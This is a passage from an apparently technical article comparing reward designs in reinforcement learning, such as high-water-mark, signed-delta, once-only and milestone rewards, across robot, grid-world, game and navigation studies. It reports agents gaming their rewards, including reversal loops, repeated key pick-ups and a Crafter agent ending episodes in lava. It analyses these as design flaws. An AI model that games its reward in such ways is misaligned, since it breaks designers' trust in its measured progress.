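Only Increment favours the looping robot. Adding a record fixes this, but so does turning the bonus into a penalty, at least in this example. Without a record, the margin is small. A robot that retreated only once every 20 steps would lose 17 points instead of 34, and would again do better than the climber. With a record, the looping robot loses a point at every step after it reaches the edge, however often it retreats.

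The arithmetic suggests that the record accounts for most of the effect, but Wang and colleagues changed both features at once. Isolating the record's effect would require training a robot with the reward in the second row of the table, with a penalty for every step that fails to improve on the previous one.

The yes-or-no form probably also let the robot take its time. Under the Distance reward, a robot 0.75 metres from its target receives about 5.1 per step and a robot at the target receives 8, so the robot loses almost 3 in reward for each step of delay. The record-based penalty doesn't create this pressure. In motion capture of the real robot, the torso stopped near the edge about a second into the climb while the robot lifted its leading leg onto the platform, and then moved on.

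Increment has the same yes-or-no form, so the form alone didn't produce a climb. We don't know whether a gentle climb needs that form, because Wang and colleagues did not test a high-water-mark reward, which depends on the size of each gain and, with their discount factor of 0.99, slightly favours a fast climb. If a robot trained on that reward with the same force penalties climbed just as gently, the record would explain the gentle climb, whereas if it rushed, the yes-or-no form would be the explanation. A further run with a signed delta would show whether this task needs a record at all.

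Designers currently settle that last question by argument. In *Fiatlux*, Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb. Their ladder-climbing task uses a high-water-mark reward for height. A fall ends the episode and has its own penalty, so they see no need to take back the reward for the climb. They use signed deltas for the full bulb-replacement task because they want the robot to lose credit when it loses progress. None of the controllers they evaluate learned from either reward, so the benchmark doesn't yet show how the two compare in training.

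### Rewarding every improvement or only thresholds

*Graph Reinforcement Learning for Exploring BSM Model Spaces* (Wojcik, Eu and Everett, 2024) compares different kinds of record-based reward for an agent that edits theories of particle physics. At each step, the agent adds a hypothetical particle, deletes one, or changes a number such as a particle's mass. Each theory's score, K, is how much better it fits a set of measurements than the Standard Model (the established theory of particles), minus 0.5 for each new particle. An episode ends when K reaches 8, which earns a reward of 100, or after 250 steps.

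On top of this, the agent receives smaller rewards along the way, which come in three versions. The first version rewards every new record. When the new score is positive, the reward is

R = K + (K − K_max),

where K_max is the old record, or zero if the old record was negative. (Scores below zero can be worse than minus 10²⁰, so improvements there earn between 0 and 1, based on logarithms.)

The part in brackets is a high-water-mark reward, but the K in front of it is not, because it gives the agent its whole score again at every record. An agent that jumps from 5 to 7 earns 7 + 2 = 9. If it makes the same improvement in four steps of 0.5, it earns 5.5 + 6 + 6.5 + 7, plus 2 for the total gain, or 27 in all. As in a reversal loop, the agent gets more reward for the same progress, though it never has to go backwards. Wojcik and colleagues worried that an agent might collect reward by making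 tiny improvements to theories that were already good.

In theory, the agent had a large incentive to advance in small steps. Going from 7 to 7.99 in steps of 0.01 would earn about 743 without discounting, several times the reward for success, and the agent could still finish afterwards.

The other two versions give a one-time bonus for passing each of a set of score thresholds. One has 11 thresholds between −10 and 8. Passing the first earns 1, passing the second earns 2, and so on, for a total of at most 66. The other adds four thresholds for extremely poor scores, starting at −10¹⁵, which raises the maximum total to 120. From the same starting score, every route to success earns the same bonus total, so tiny steps have no advantage.

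If agents had exploited the first version, they would have spent longer on each theory and completed fewer of them. Wojcik and colleagues tried 24 combinations of network design and training options, ran ten independent trials per setting with 1.6 million theories examined in each trial, and counted the successes. The version with 11 thresholds had more successes than the first version in 12 combinations and fewer in the other 12. The version with 15 thresholds did worse than the first in 20 combinations, so bonuses for escaping hopeless theories may be a distraction.

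These counts are rough. Each average excludes trials that found nothing and uses whichever exploration setting worked best. Trials with identical settings also varied widely, with the ten in the most productive configuration finding between 3,591 and 10,246 successful theories. Wojcik and colleagues concluded that the form of the reward made little difference.

One likely reason the agents didn't creep is that they lacked the precision to make a long series of tiny improvements. They learned to choose the right order of magnitude for a number but had trouble with exact values. An agent with better control might have found the exploit. All three versions depend on the best score so far in the episode, so the study can't show what would have happened without that record.

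### Picking up a key 297 times

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tests repeated rewards more directly. The agent moves through a small grid, where it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In one condition, it received a fixed bonus for events such as picking up the key, with no limit on repeats. All 20 training runs ended in a reversal loop, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. The maximum is about 320, since the agent has to drop the key before it can pick it up again. With the same learning settings but only the task reward, agents made a median of 5.7 pick-ups per episode.

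In another condition, each event earned its bonus only once per episode. None of those 20 runs ended in a loop, and all 20 learned the task.

The difference in looping is so clear that the repeatable bonus certainly caused the looping, but the agents might have failed at the task even without the bonus. Metoyer ran the two conditions in separate rounds with different random seeds, and the runs with repeatable bonuses also lacked a common step that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience. Without that step, agents given only the task reward learned the task in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 with it.

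In an earlier version of the once-only condition, Metoyer's automatic rule labelled all ten runs as loops because the agents made more than five pick-ups or door movements per episode. Replays showed that the agents were instead dragging out their episodes. The once-only rule had removed the reward for repetition, but the agents still hadn't learned to finish.

### Loops that earn nothing

Metoyer's main experiments show that agents can loop even when looping loses them reward. The agent had three "needs" that grew over time: to see new places, to pick up objects and to open doors. At each step, it gained reward equal to any fall in its total need, or lost reward equal to any rise. This is a signed delta, so the agent's total reward can't exceed its starting need of 0.75.

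Agents nevertheless learned to drop the key and pick it up again, in as many as 18 of 20 runs when the needs grew quickly. This loop kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum. In a group of runs for which Metoyer reports totals, the looping agents earned between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode from this reward. On all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, a route that solved the task would have earned more overall than the looping policies.

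Whether agents got stuck in a loop depended on the learning algorithm and the task. At one growth rate, 9 of 20 runs with the rescaling step ended in a loop, compared with none of 20 without it. In a second grid task, agents also picked up the key repeatedly early in training, up to a median peak of 28 times per episode, but nearly all stopped, and every run solved the task.

A once-only reward can fail in the same way. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that needed metal for a task and received a reward only for its first contact with it. The agent picked up the metal, then kept dropping it and picking it up until its 100 steps ran out. In a hunting task, another agent with a one-time reward picked up an axe and then did nothing useful. Both agents had trained in a single continuing run, without the regular resets of episodic training.

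The repeated pick-ups earned nothing, so the reward itself can't have favoured them. Perhaps the agent couldn't tell that the reward was gone. The training program records that the agent has already received it, but if the agent doesn't observe this record, metal on the ground looks the same before and after the first pick-up, so the agent may keep repeating the action that once earned it a reward.

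## Do they explore better than plain progress differences?

A signed delta already prevents reversal loops without any memory, so any advantage of keeping a record of the best progress so far must come from how lost progress is treated. In some tasks, an agent must lose progress before it can make more, and a high-water-mark reward, unlike a signed delta, doesn't penalize that loss.

### A seven-step detour

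Suppose an agent stands in cell 5 of a longer corridor. A locked door blocks the way to cell 6, and the agent can open it only by stepping on a button in cell 2. It must go back three cells and then forward four. The cell number still measures progress, and the agent's record is 5.

| Reward | 5→4 | 4→3 | 3→2 | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | Total | Total at discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
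| Signed delta | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.20 |
| High-water-mark reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Either reward, standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, both rewards total 1 for the detour. With a discount factor of 0.9, the signed delta totals −0.20 because the losses come first and are discounted less than the gains. An agent with no other reward therefore does better by never moving. The high-water-mark reward is never negative. It gives 1 at the seventh step, which is discounted to 0.9⁶, or 0.53.

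But a discount factor of 0.9 is unusually low. At the more usual 0.99, the signed delta gives 0.85 for the same detour and the high-water-mark reward gives 0.94. The signed delta would turn negative again only if the agent had to retreat ten cells to gain one. So with typical settings, the penalty for retreating doesn't change which policy is best unless the detour is long.

Potential-based shaping also favours the detour, even at a discount factor of 0.9. With the cell number as potential, the discounted shaping rewards over seven steps add up to 0.9⁷ × 6 − 5 = −2.13 for the detour and 0.9⁷ × 5 − 5 = −2.61 for standing still, a difference of 0.48. The depth of the retreat affects the detour's sum only through the number of steps it takes.

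An agent loses 0.6 per step by waiting in cell 6 and 0.5 by waiting in cell 5, so an agent that stayed in cell 6 forever would eventually lose its entire lead of 0.48.

### Charging an agent that is still learning

These sums compare finished policies. While an agent is still learning and has never opened the door, none of its retreats has led to the reward in cell 6. A signed delta penalizes each of those retreats, so training makes retreats rarer.

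That can make the solution very hard to find. An agent that picks each direction with equal probability completes the seven moves in a row about once in 128 attempts. If training has cut its chance of stepping back to one in ten, it completes them about once in 1,500 attempts. Under the high-water-mark reward, stepping back earns the same reward as waiting, so the reward doesn't discourage it.

Potential-based shaping has this problem too. The step from cell 5 to cell 4 gives a reward of −1.4, compared with −0.5 for waiting. The 1999 theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the best, but an agent may still stop exploring before it finds that policy.

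In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) use a task in which an agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path doesn't change, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can learn the route by trial and error. The agent has 128 steps to reach the goal and receives a reward of 1 if it does. They trained six network designs, five of them with memory, ten times each.

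With the success-only reward, the designs with memory reached the goal in 14 to 20% of test episodes. Malegaonkar and colleagues then penalized the agent 1/128 for every step off the path. An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty, so the best policy stayed the same, but success fell to 0% for every design. The agents still moved at random, but only on tiles they had found to be safe, until time ran out.

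A similar penalty caused no such collapse in a second task, where the agent must remember an object it saw near the start. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent having nowhere to wait without a penalty, since the penalty in that task applied to every move.

This is indirect evidence about signed deltas. A signed delta gives back its penalty when the agent regains the lost ground, whereas Malegaonkar and colleagues never gave theirs back. Their task also rewards an agent for avoiding the penalized steps, while the locked door makes them necessary. But in both cases, exploring is penalized immediately, waiting isn't, and the agent hasn't yet seen what exploration could bring. Their result also suggests that a simple precaution for anyone who keeps a signed delta could be to penalize every step, including those spent waiting.

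### Sonic in the Labyrinth Zone

A well-known use of the high-water-mark reward comes from *Sonic the Hedgehog*. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of 58 levels from three Sonic games. The player mostly runs to the right, and a level ends at a set horizontal position. The benchmark's own reward is based on the signed change in the player's horizontal position, scaled so that reaching the end of any level earns 9,000, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for finishing quickly.

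Horizontal position is a poor measure of progress in some levels. In the second act of the Labyrinth Zone, the player has to run right, then a long way left, then right again by another route. An average player takes 20 to 30 seconds to go left and then return to the earlier best position. Until the agent gets back there, its total reward under the signed delta is lower than it was before it turned round.

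Nichol and colleagues therefore trained their agents on a different reward, the increase in the maximum horizontal position reached so far in the episode. They report that this gave a "sizable performance boost", but they give no figure for it and no scores for agents trained on the signed reward, so we don't know how large the boost was or how much it varied between levels.

The new reward applied only to training, and the benchmark still scored agents on the original signed reward, so at least the boost doesn't come from more generous scoring. For example, an agent that ran far to the right and then died on its way back was scored on where it died.

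The agents scored far below people. Rainbow, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, averaged 2,749 on the test levels after a million steps of practice on each. PPO averaged 1,489, or 3,128 when it had first trained on the other levels. Four human players averaged 7,438. Not penalizing agents for moving backward evidently left most of the problem unsolved, though the short practice time also severely limited them.

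One reason, according to Nichol and colleagues, is that the changed reward gives no information about when or how the agent should go back. It removes the penalty for turning left in the Labyrinth Zone, but the agent gets the same reward for turning left there as for running into a wall.

### The silence after a retreat

Once an agent drops below its record, the reward is zero at every step until it passes the record again. In the corridor, the agent receives six zeros and then a 1. It gets no sign that pressing the button was useful or, on the way back, that it is heading in the right direction. Within that stretch, the high-water-mark reward works like a success-only reward for beating the old record.

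A signed delta is more informative in the second half of a detour because it rewards the agent for every cell regained, but it discourages the agent from starting the detour. The high-water-mark reward doesn't discourage the start, but it gives no guidance on the way back.

In the Labyrinth Zone, the agent goes 20 to 30 seconds without a reward, which is 300 to 450 steps at about 15 actions per second. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Nichol and colleagues used for PPO, a reward that far away is worth only 1 to 5% of its full value when the agent has to turn round. A much smaller but more immediate reward could easily outweigh it.

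Accidental retreats have the same effect. If an agent slips from cell 5 to cell 2, the high-water-mark reward gives it nothing for climbing back to 5. An agent that has already learned to climb may not need a reward for this, but one that is still learning gets nothing for practising the climb again, at least until the next episode.

### Robots that search houses

Object navigation is a task in which a robot must find, say, a bed or an apple in a house it has never seen. Researchers have used a high-water-mark reward for it for years. Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot in 10,000 houses that their program ProcTHOR had generated, with the reward

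rₜ = max(0, d_min − dₜ) + sₜ − 0.01.

Here dₜ is the robot's distance in metres from the nearest reachable object of the right kind, and d_min is the smallest such distance at any earlier step. The term sₜ is 10 if the robot correctly announces that it has found the object, and zero otherwise. The constant penalty of 0.01 per step means that waiting lowers the robot's total reward.

The reward uses straight-line distance, which ignores walls. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from a bed in the next room, and the way to the door first takes it 3 metres further from the bed. A signed delta would subtract 3 over that part of the route. Deitke and colleagues' reward subtracts only the step penalty of 0.01, which adds up to 0.12 over the 12 steps of 25 centimetres.

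Once the robot has learned to reach the bed, this difference matters little, because the reward of 10 for success outweighs the temporary loss of 3. It matters more early in training, when the robot has rarely or never found anything.

A better progress measure could remove much of the problem. If the program measured distance along the shortest walkable route, going to the door would count as progress and a signed delta would reward it. Whether a retreat is penalized depends on the progress measure as much as on the reward built on it. But the robot doesn't know where the bed is, so it has to look into some wrong rooms. A signed delta on route length would penalize it for going into each one, until it turned back.

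This fits the reason given in *PoliFormer*, which states that giving the robot no negative reward for moving away from the target encourages exploration. *PoliFormer* also states that its reward follows ProcTHOR's and uses the same software library. ProcTHOR's formula measures each gain from the record, so the PoliFormer code probably does too. If so, the loophole in PoliFormer's printed definition, which measures gains from the previous step, is only in the wording.

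The wording changed further in *HiRO-Nav*, where Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a navigation agent that decides at each step whether to reason in words before it acts. They write that they use PoliFormer's reward, but they describe a clipped delta, in which the agent receives the reduction in distance at the current step if it has moved closer, and zero otherwise. Their description doesn't mention earlier distances.

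Taken literally, this reward would give a large return for a reversal loop. The agent can move forward or backward by 20 centimetres, so it could face the target and alternate between the two moves. Each pair of moves would earn 0.20 and lose 0.02 in step penalties. Over the 300 steps that Zhao and colleagues allow in training, the loop would earn 27, compared with 10 for success. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop would still be worth about 8.5, while the bonus for succeeding after 100 steps would be worth less than 4.

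Zhao and colleagues report no such loop, and their finished agent found the object in 81% of 200 test tasks. The code may keep the record that the description leaves out. Or the agent may have had too little time to discover the loop, because it started from a model that had already learned to imitate expert routes, and each of its two reinforcement learning stages lasted only ten updates. The researchers also kept the version with the highest success rate from each stage, which would have filtered out a looping agent.

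In the first stage, performance fell after the sixth update. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to a cautious policy that often moved backward to avoid collisions, but an agent in a reversal loop would also move backward often. Plotting the distance reward per episode could distinguish between the two explanations.

None of these three projects tested the reward itself. Deitke and colleagues varied the number of houses, *PoliFormer* compared networks for vision and memory, and Zhao and colleagues varied the reasoning strategy and the training stages. Each project took its reward from an earlier project. Their good results show that robots can learn to search houses with a high-water-mark reward, but a signed delta might have worked as well.

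### Paying for new places once per episode

Researchers have tested the once-only rule more directly in novelty bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states whether or not they bring it closer to the goal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, start from a count N(s) of how often the agent has visited state s during the whole of training. A move from s to s′ earns

max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0),

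but only if this is the agent's first visit to s′ in the current episode.

The formula is a clipped delta with novelty as the progress measure. Zhang and colleagues clip it to avoid penalizing the agent for returning from a new state to a familiar one, which is also the argument for not penalizing retreats in the corridor. Without the first-visit limit, clipping would let the agent collect reward by going back and forth, as in the usual loop. Stepping from a state with 100 visits to one with 2 earns 0.49, and the agent could repeat the step until the novelty wore off.

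In large environments, exact counts are useless because hardly any state recurs. The method therefore trains a neural network to predict the output of a second, fixed network, and treats a large prediction error as a sign of novelty. This is called random network distillation (RND), and researchers also use the error as a bonus by itself.

The team tested the parts of the method separately in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys whose layout changes from episode to episode. Adding the first-visit limit to plain RND let it solve two tasks it had otherwise failed, although it still failed two harder ones. In *NovelD*, a 2021 revision of the work, Zhang, Xu and colleagues reported that removing the limit from their own method lowered its performance.

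Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found an even larger effect in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*. For NovelD and two other methods, RIDE and AGAC, they removed the part of the bonus that depends on visits within the episode. In five runs each, all three failed to learn a MiniGrid task that they had learned with that part included. Results were similar on other MiniGrid tasks.

Only NovelD has a strict once-only rule. RIDE divides its bonus by the square root of the number of visits in the episode, so if nothing else changes, 100 visits to a state earn 18.6 times as much as one. Henaff and colleagues' E3B rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the episode. In a simple grid, this amounts to dividing the bonus by the number of visits, so 100 visits earn about 5.2 times as much as one. A shrinking bonus can evidently be enough, even though it still rewards repetition.

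The limit may help in two ways, by stopping agents from going back and forth and by directing them to places they haven't yet seen in the current episode's layout. According to *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023), the original RIDE and NovelD papers give only the first reason. But the study also describes environments that change every episode, where a bonus for novelty within the episode succeeds and a bonus for novelty over the whole of training fails. Removing the limit takes away both effects, so success rates alone can't show which loss made the agents fail.

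Zhang and colleagues also tested the clipping by varying the lowest value the bonus could take, which is more relevant to whether to penalize retreats. Zero worked best. In *BeBold*, they had already concluded that a negative reward for moving from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one is a poor choice.

This supports not penalizing retreats, but the first-visit limit may have stayed in place during the test. If it did, an agent that retraced its own steps would have received no penalty even without clipping, because it had already visited those states. The penalty would have applied only to familiar states that the agent was entering for the first time in that episode. The formula printed for the test omits the limit, so it doesn't settle whether the limit applied.

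First-visit bonuses can also help an agent succeed despite a badly designed reward. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added the NovelD bonus to the task with the penalty for leaving the path, success rose from zero to 57% and 59% for the two best network designs. The bonus averaged only 0.3 times the penalty per step, so it can't have worked just by outweighing the penalty.

Another version of the task gave the agent a tiny reward for stepping onto tiles it already knew. Collecting this reward forever would have been worth only 0.16, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Without a bonus, success still dropped to between 2% and 7% for the designs with memory. The NovelD bonus brought the best two back to 53% and 57%.

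Exploration bonuses helped less when the reward already guided the agent well. In a version that gave a reward of 0.1 for forward progress along the hidden path, adding E3B lowered success for four of the five designs with memory. NovelD's bonus, which the agent receives on fewer steps, did little harm and raised one design's success from 67% to 82%.

All of this assumes that the program can recognise a state the agent has already visited. In MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, the observation includes a clock, so no two observations in an episode are identical and every step counts as a first visit. Henaff and colleagues report that standard NovelD failed completely there. When they identified states only by the agent's position, NovelD solved a task with several rooms but failed one that depends on using an object. When they used only the game's text messages, it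 solved the object task but failed the one with several rooms.

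## Do they teach faster than a reward for success alone?

A success-only reward gives an agent no reason to go in circles, because the agent receives nothing along the way and the episode ends when it succeeds. This reward also requires no measure of progress and no record of past progress. Its weakness is that an agent acting at random can take a very long time to reach its first success.

### How long a random walk takes

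Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor and the goal is 20 cells away. It steps left or right with equal probability, except in cell 0, where a wall leaves it only the step to the right. Let tₖ be the average number of steps it needs to get from cell k to cell k + 1. From cell 0 this takes one step. From any later cell, the agent steps right half of the time and is done. The other half of the time it steps left, and must first return to cell k and then try again. So

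tₖ = 1 + ½(tₖ₋₁ + tₖ),

which simplifies to tₖ = tₖ₋₁ + 2. The averages are therefore 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the first n of them add up to n². The agent needs 400 steps on average to reach the goal, but only 25 to reach a milestone in cell 5.

If episodes end after 100 steps, the agent reaches cell 5 in about 99% of them but cell 20 in about 9%.

The milestone helps because training can begin to favour steps to the right long before the agent has seen the goal. It doesn't shorten the random walk to the goal, which still takes 400 steps. Suppose, generously, that a single reward teaches the agent to walk straight to the milestone where it received it. With milestones in cells 5, 10 and 15, the agent would need 25 steps for the first stretch and about 35 for each of the other three, or about 130 in total.

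A corridor is also forgiving, since a wrong step sets the agent back only one cell. *Curriculum Learning with Hindsight Experience Replay for Sequential Object Manipulation Tasks* (2020) considers a harsher toy problem, in which the agent must make n correct choices in a row and one mistake ruins the attempt. If each choice is correct with probability p, the first success takes about (1/p)ⁿ attempts. With 20 choices and p = 1/2, that is about a million. If there is a milestone after every fifth choice, and one reward is again enough to teach a stretch, each of the four stretches takes 32 attempts and the whole task takes 128.

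### Which moves deserve the credit?

Once the agent has succeeded, training has to determine which earlier actions contributed to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. A 400-step walk to cell 20 contains 210 steps to the right and 190 to the left. If training makes every action in a successful episode a little more likely, it strengthens the useful steps and the useless ones almost equally. A 25-step walk to cell 5 contains 15 steps to the right and 10 to the left, so the useful steps stand out much more clearly.

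Discounting also favours short delays. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward on the 400th step is worth less than 2% of its full value when discounted to the first step, while one on the 25th step is worth 79%.

In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) worked out how much milestones speed up value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly updates the estimated value of each state from the states next to it. Each update carries the effect of a reward one step further, so with a reward only at the goal, the method needs as many updates as there are steps from the start to the goal. If every route passes the same milestones in the same order, and the agent can reach each milestone only once, the number falls to the longest gap between them. In the 20-cell corridor with a milestone every five cells, it falls from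 20 to 5. The result assumes that actions have predictable effects. It also leaves out the time needed to find the first milestone, because value iteration starts with a complete map.

In a small version of Pacman, the player wins by eating all the food before a ghost catches it. Agents received a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. After 1,000 training games, agents with no other reward won 0.6% of test games. Agents that also received 1 for each food pellet won 78%, and agents that received 10 per pellet won 94%. After 2,500 training games, all three groups won between 96% and 98%, so the pellet rewards sped up learning but hardly changed the eventual win rate.

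### Steps that earn nothing

A milestone reward comes soon after an action only if that action leads directly to the milestone. A preparatory step, such as pressing the button in the corridor with the locked door, earns no reward until later, and the delay is longer still with a success-only reward.

An agent that slips back also has farther to go before its next reward. If it has collected the milestones in cells 5 and 10 and slips from cell 12 to cell 6, it is nine cells from its next reward, in cell 15, even though the milestones are only five cells apart.

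### Checkpoints on a football pitch

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of reward directly in a simulated football game. The agent controls a team of eleven, one player at a time, against a rule-based opponent. A match lasts 3,000 steps, or five minutes. The goals-only reward is 1 for each goal scored and −1 for each goal conceded.

The checkpoint reward adds rewards for bringing the ball forward. The program divides the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from the goal and gives the agent 0.1 the first time in a match that its team has the ball in each region. If the team scores before visiting every region, the agent also receives the remaining checkpoint rewards, so it loses no reward by scoring from a distance.

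Because of this last rule, every match in which the team scores at least once brings exactly 1 in checkpoint rewards without discounting, however the ball got there. Among those matches, the checkpoints can't favor one way of playing over another. They matter in matches where the team doesn't score, because they give partial credit for failed attacks.

Kurach and colleagues trained three algorithms: PPO, IMPALA (which spreads the collection of experience over hundreds of machines) and Ape-X DQN (which learns the value of each action and replays stored experience). They tuned the settings separately for each reward and ran each combination five times. The scores are average goal differences per match:

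| Algorithm and training steps | Easy, goals only | Easy, checkpoints | Medium, goals only | Medium, checkpoints | Hard, goals only | Hard, checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 50 million | 0.09 | 8.71 | −0.84 | 1.11 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 20 million | −0.01 | −1.00 | −0.89 | −1.86 | −1.38 | −2.24 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | 5.14 | 12.83 | −0.36 | 5.54 | −0.47 | 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million | 8.16 | 7.06 | 2.01 | 2.18 | 0.27 | 1.20 |

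PPO gained a lot on the easy level, where it had learned almost nothing in 50 million steps when rewarded for goals alone. IMPALA gained on every level by the end of training, although it was behind after 20 million steps. Ape-X DQN gained little, and its drop on the easy level was about as large as the variation between runs.

Kurach and colleagues don't explain the difference between the algorithms, but the algorithms' settings suggest that Ape-X DQN had less to gain from milestones because it already handled long delays and rare successes. Its tuned discount factor was 0.999, compared with 0.993 to 0.997 for the other two. A goal 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value at 0.999 and only 12% at 0.993. Ape-X DQN can also replay the same rare goal many times.

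The choice of reward also mattered less when a goal was close. In short practice scenarios with an empty goal, PPO and IMPALA learned to score within a million steps under either reward. These results are from 2019, but the checkpoints are still in use. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents with the same ten rewards of 0.1 in a shorter scenario that ends with the first goal.

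### Crafter, then and now

When Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter, its once-only achievements were far from easy to collect. An agent has a million steps to learn, and its score combines its success rates on all 22 achievements:

S = exp((1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1,

where sᵢ is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. The logarithm favours rare achievements. Going from no diamonds to diamonds in 1% of episodes raises the average logarithm 13 times as much as going from 90% to 95% on wood.

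DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and trains inside it, scored 10.0%. PPO scored 4.6%, Rainbow 4.3% and random actions 1.6%, while five experienced human players scored 50.5%. All three trained agents collected iron in 0.0% of episodes (rounded), and a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They would therefore have learned nothing from a reward for the diamond alone, but they learned to gather wood and make simple tools from the once-only achievement rewards.

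By 2025, *CrafterDojo* (2025) could report a trained policy that beat human experts on every one of the 22 achievements. In October 2026, *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* reported what happens when PPO trains on the same rewards for up to 100 billion steps, with a symbolic description of the game in place of images. Most achievements reached 90% or more within a billion steps. The slowest ones show how much practice the deep end of the task took (success rates in percent):

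| Achievement | Human experts (2021) | PPO, 100 million steps | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an iron pickaxe | 26 | 35.3 | 74.4 | 96.6 | 94.4 |
| Collect a diamond | 12 | 0.7 | 14.9 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| Eat a ripe plant | 8 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 20.3 | 52.8 |

Growing the plant is a good example of a stretch without reward. The agent receives 1 for planting a sapling, which it quickly learns to do, and another 1 for eating the ripe plant, which according to Hafner happens many hundreds of steps later. It receives nothing for protecting the plant in between. At this agent's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away is worth less than 1% of its full value.

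The agent also had little incentive to survive once it had collected the easy achievements. It ended 69% of 10,000 test episodes by walking into lava. Each point of health lost reduces the reward by 0.1, but death in lava carries no penalty, so an agent that is about to starve and expects no more achievements gets a higher total reward by ending the episode. Even when the agent had not collected a diamond, and could still have earned a reward of 1 for it, 64% of episodes ended in lava. A second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, did not do this, and it collected diamonds and ate plants much more often.

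Agents still rarely reach the deepest achievements when training is short. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026), which has a language model suggest goals to the learning agent, reports low success rates on these achievements after five million steps.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

The Minecraft version is harder, because the agent starts at a random place in a large three-dimensional world. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) called it "practically impossible" to find a diamond by naive random exploration, and added smaller rewards for the items needed to obtain one. In the *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022), an episode could last 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes of play.

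*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) rewarded every needed item until the agent had enough, much like the capped rewards in the iron-pickaxe budget. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* rewarded each item only once, yet its agent, DreamerV3, was still the first to collect diamonds from scratch, without human examples or a curriculum. The work included fixing the final reward. The original program ended the episode as soon as the agent broke the diamond ore, often before it had picked up the diamond, so many successful attempts went unrewarded.

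In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) then trained an agent, Dreamer 4, without any practice in the game itself. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and from practice inside its own model of the game. In hour-long test episodes, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. Each of its 20 training tasks, such as making a particular tool, had its own reward for success alone, and during the test a fixed sequence of prompts led the agent from one task to the next. The intermediate steps therefore served as instructions rather than as bonuses within one long task.

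Language-model agents now go much further without any milestone reward in the game. Four agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) were told only to defeat the dragon at the end of the game, and did so in about 27 hours. They controlled their players through Mineflayer, a software library whose search function can find blocks that a player couldn't see. When *EviCraft* removed that advantage, three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs, down from 76% to 94% with it. The strongest model reached one in 72% of runs without it.

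One of these models also played parts of the task separately. Without access to hidden information, it completed 148 of 150 attempts at parts where it already had or could see what it needed, but only 41 of 150 where it had to find something first. A reward for each newly crafted item would help such an agent little, because it already knows the recipes. It struggles with the search between milestones, where the once-only reward is zero.

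### The case for rewarding success alone

Every milestone is a guess about the route, and a wrong one can give a detour more reward than a shorter route, as in the city-navigation task. Zhai and colleagues prove that when different routes pass different milestones, the agent can find the goal sooner in training but may miss the shortest path to it.

Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and takes ten steps, while a 14-step route to it passes a milestone worth 0.1 on the third step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route is worth 0.91 and the longer one 0.98, so the agent does better by taking the longer route. The football rule would fix this by also giving the agent the missed 0.1 when it reaches the goal, which would make the direct route worth 1.00. A success-only reward doesn't have this problem, and it offers no partial credit that an agent could pursue instead of the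 goal.

The best-known experimental support comes from *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They trained a simulated two-joint arm to move its fingertip to a target. One reward subtracted the fingertip's distance from the target at each step and added 1 for each step the fingertip was inside the target. Another subtracted 1 at every step until the arm came almost to rest at the target, which ended the episode. The second reward isn't quite a success-only reward, because it penalizes time, but it doesn't depend on how close the arm is to the target before it succeeds.

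The arm learned faster with the distance reward, but over 30 runs of each, the constant penalty produced better final policies. These reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one. When Vasan and colleagues scored the policies by the distance reward, those trained with the constant penalty still did as well on the easy version and better on the hard one. On two real robot arms, they were only marginally faster.

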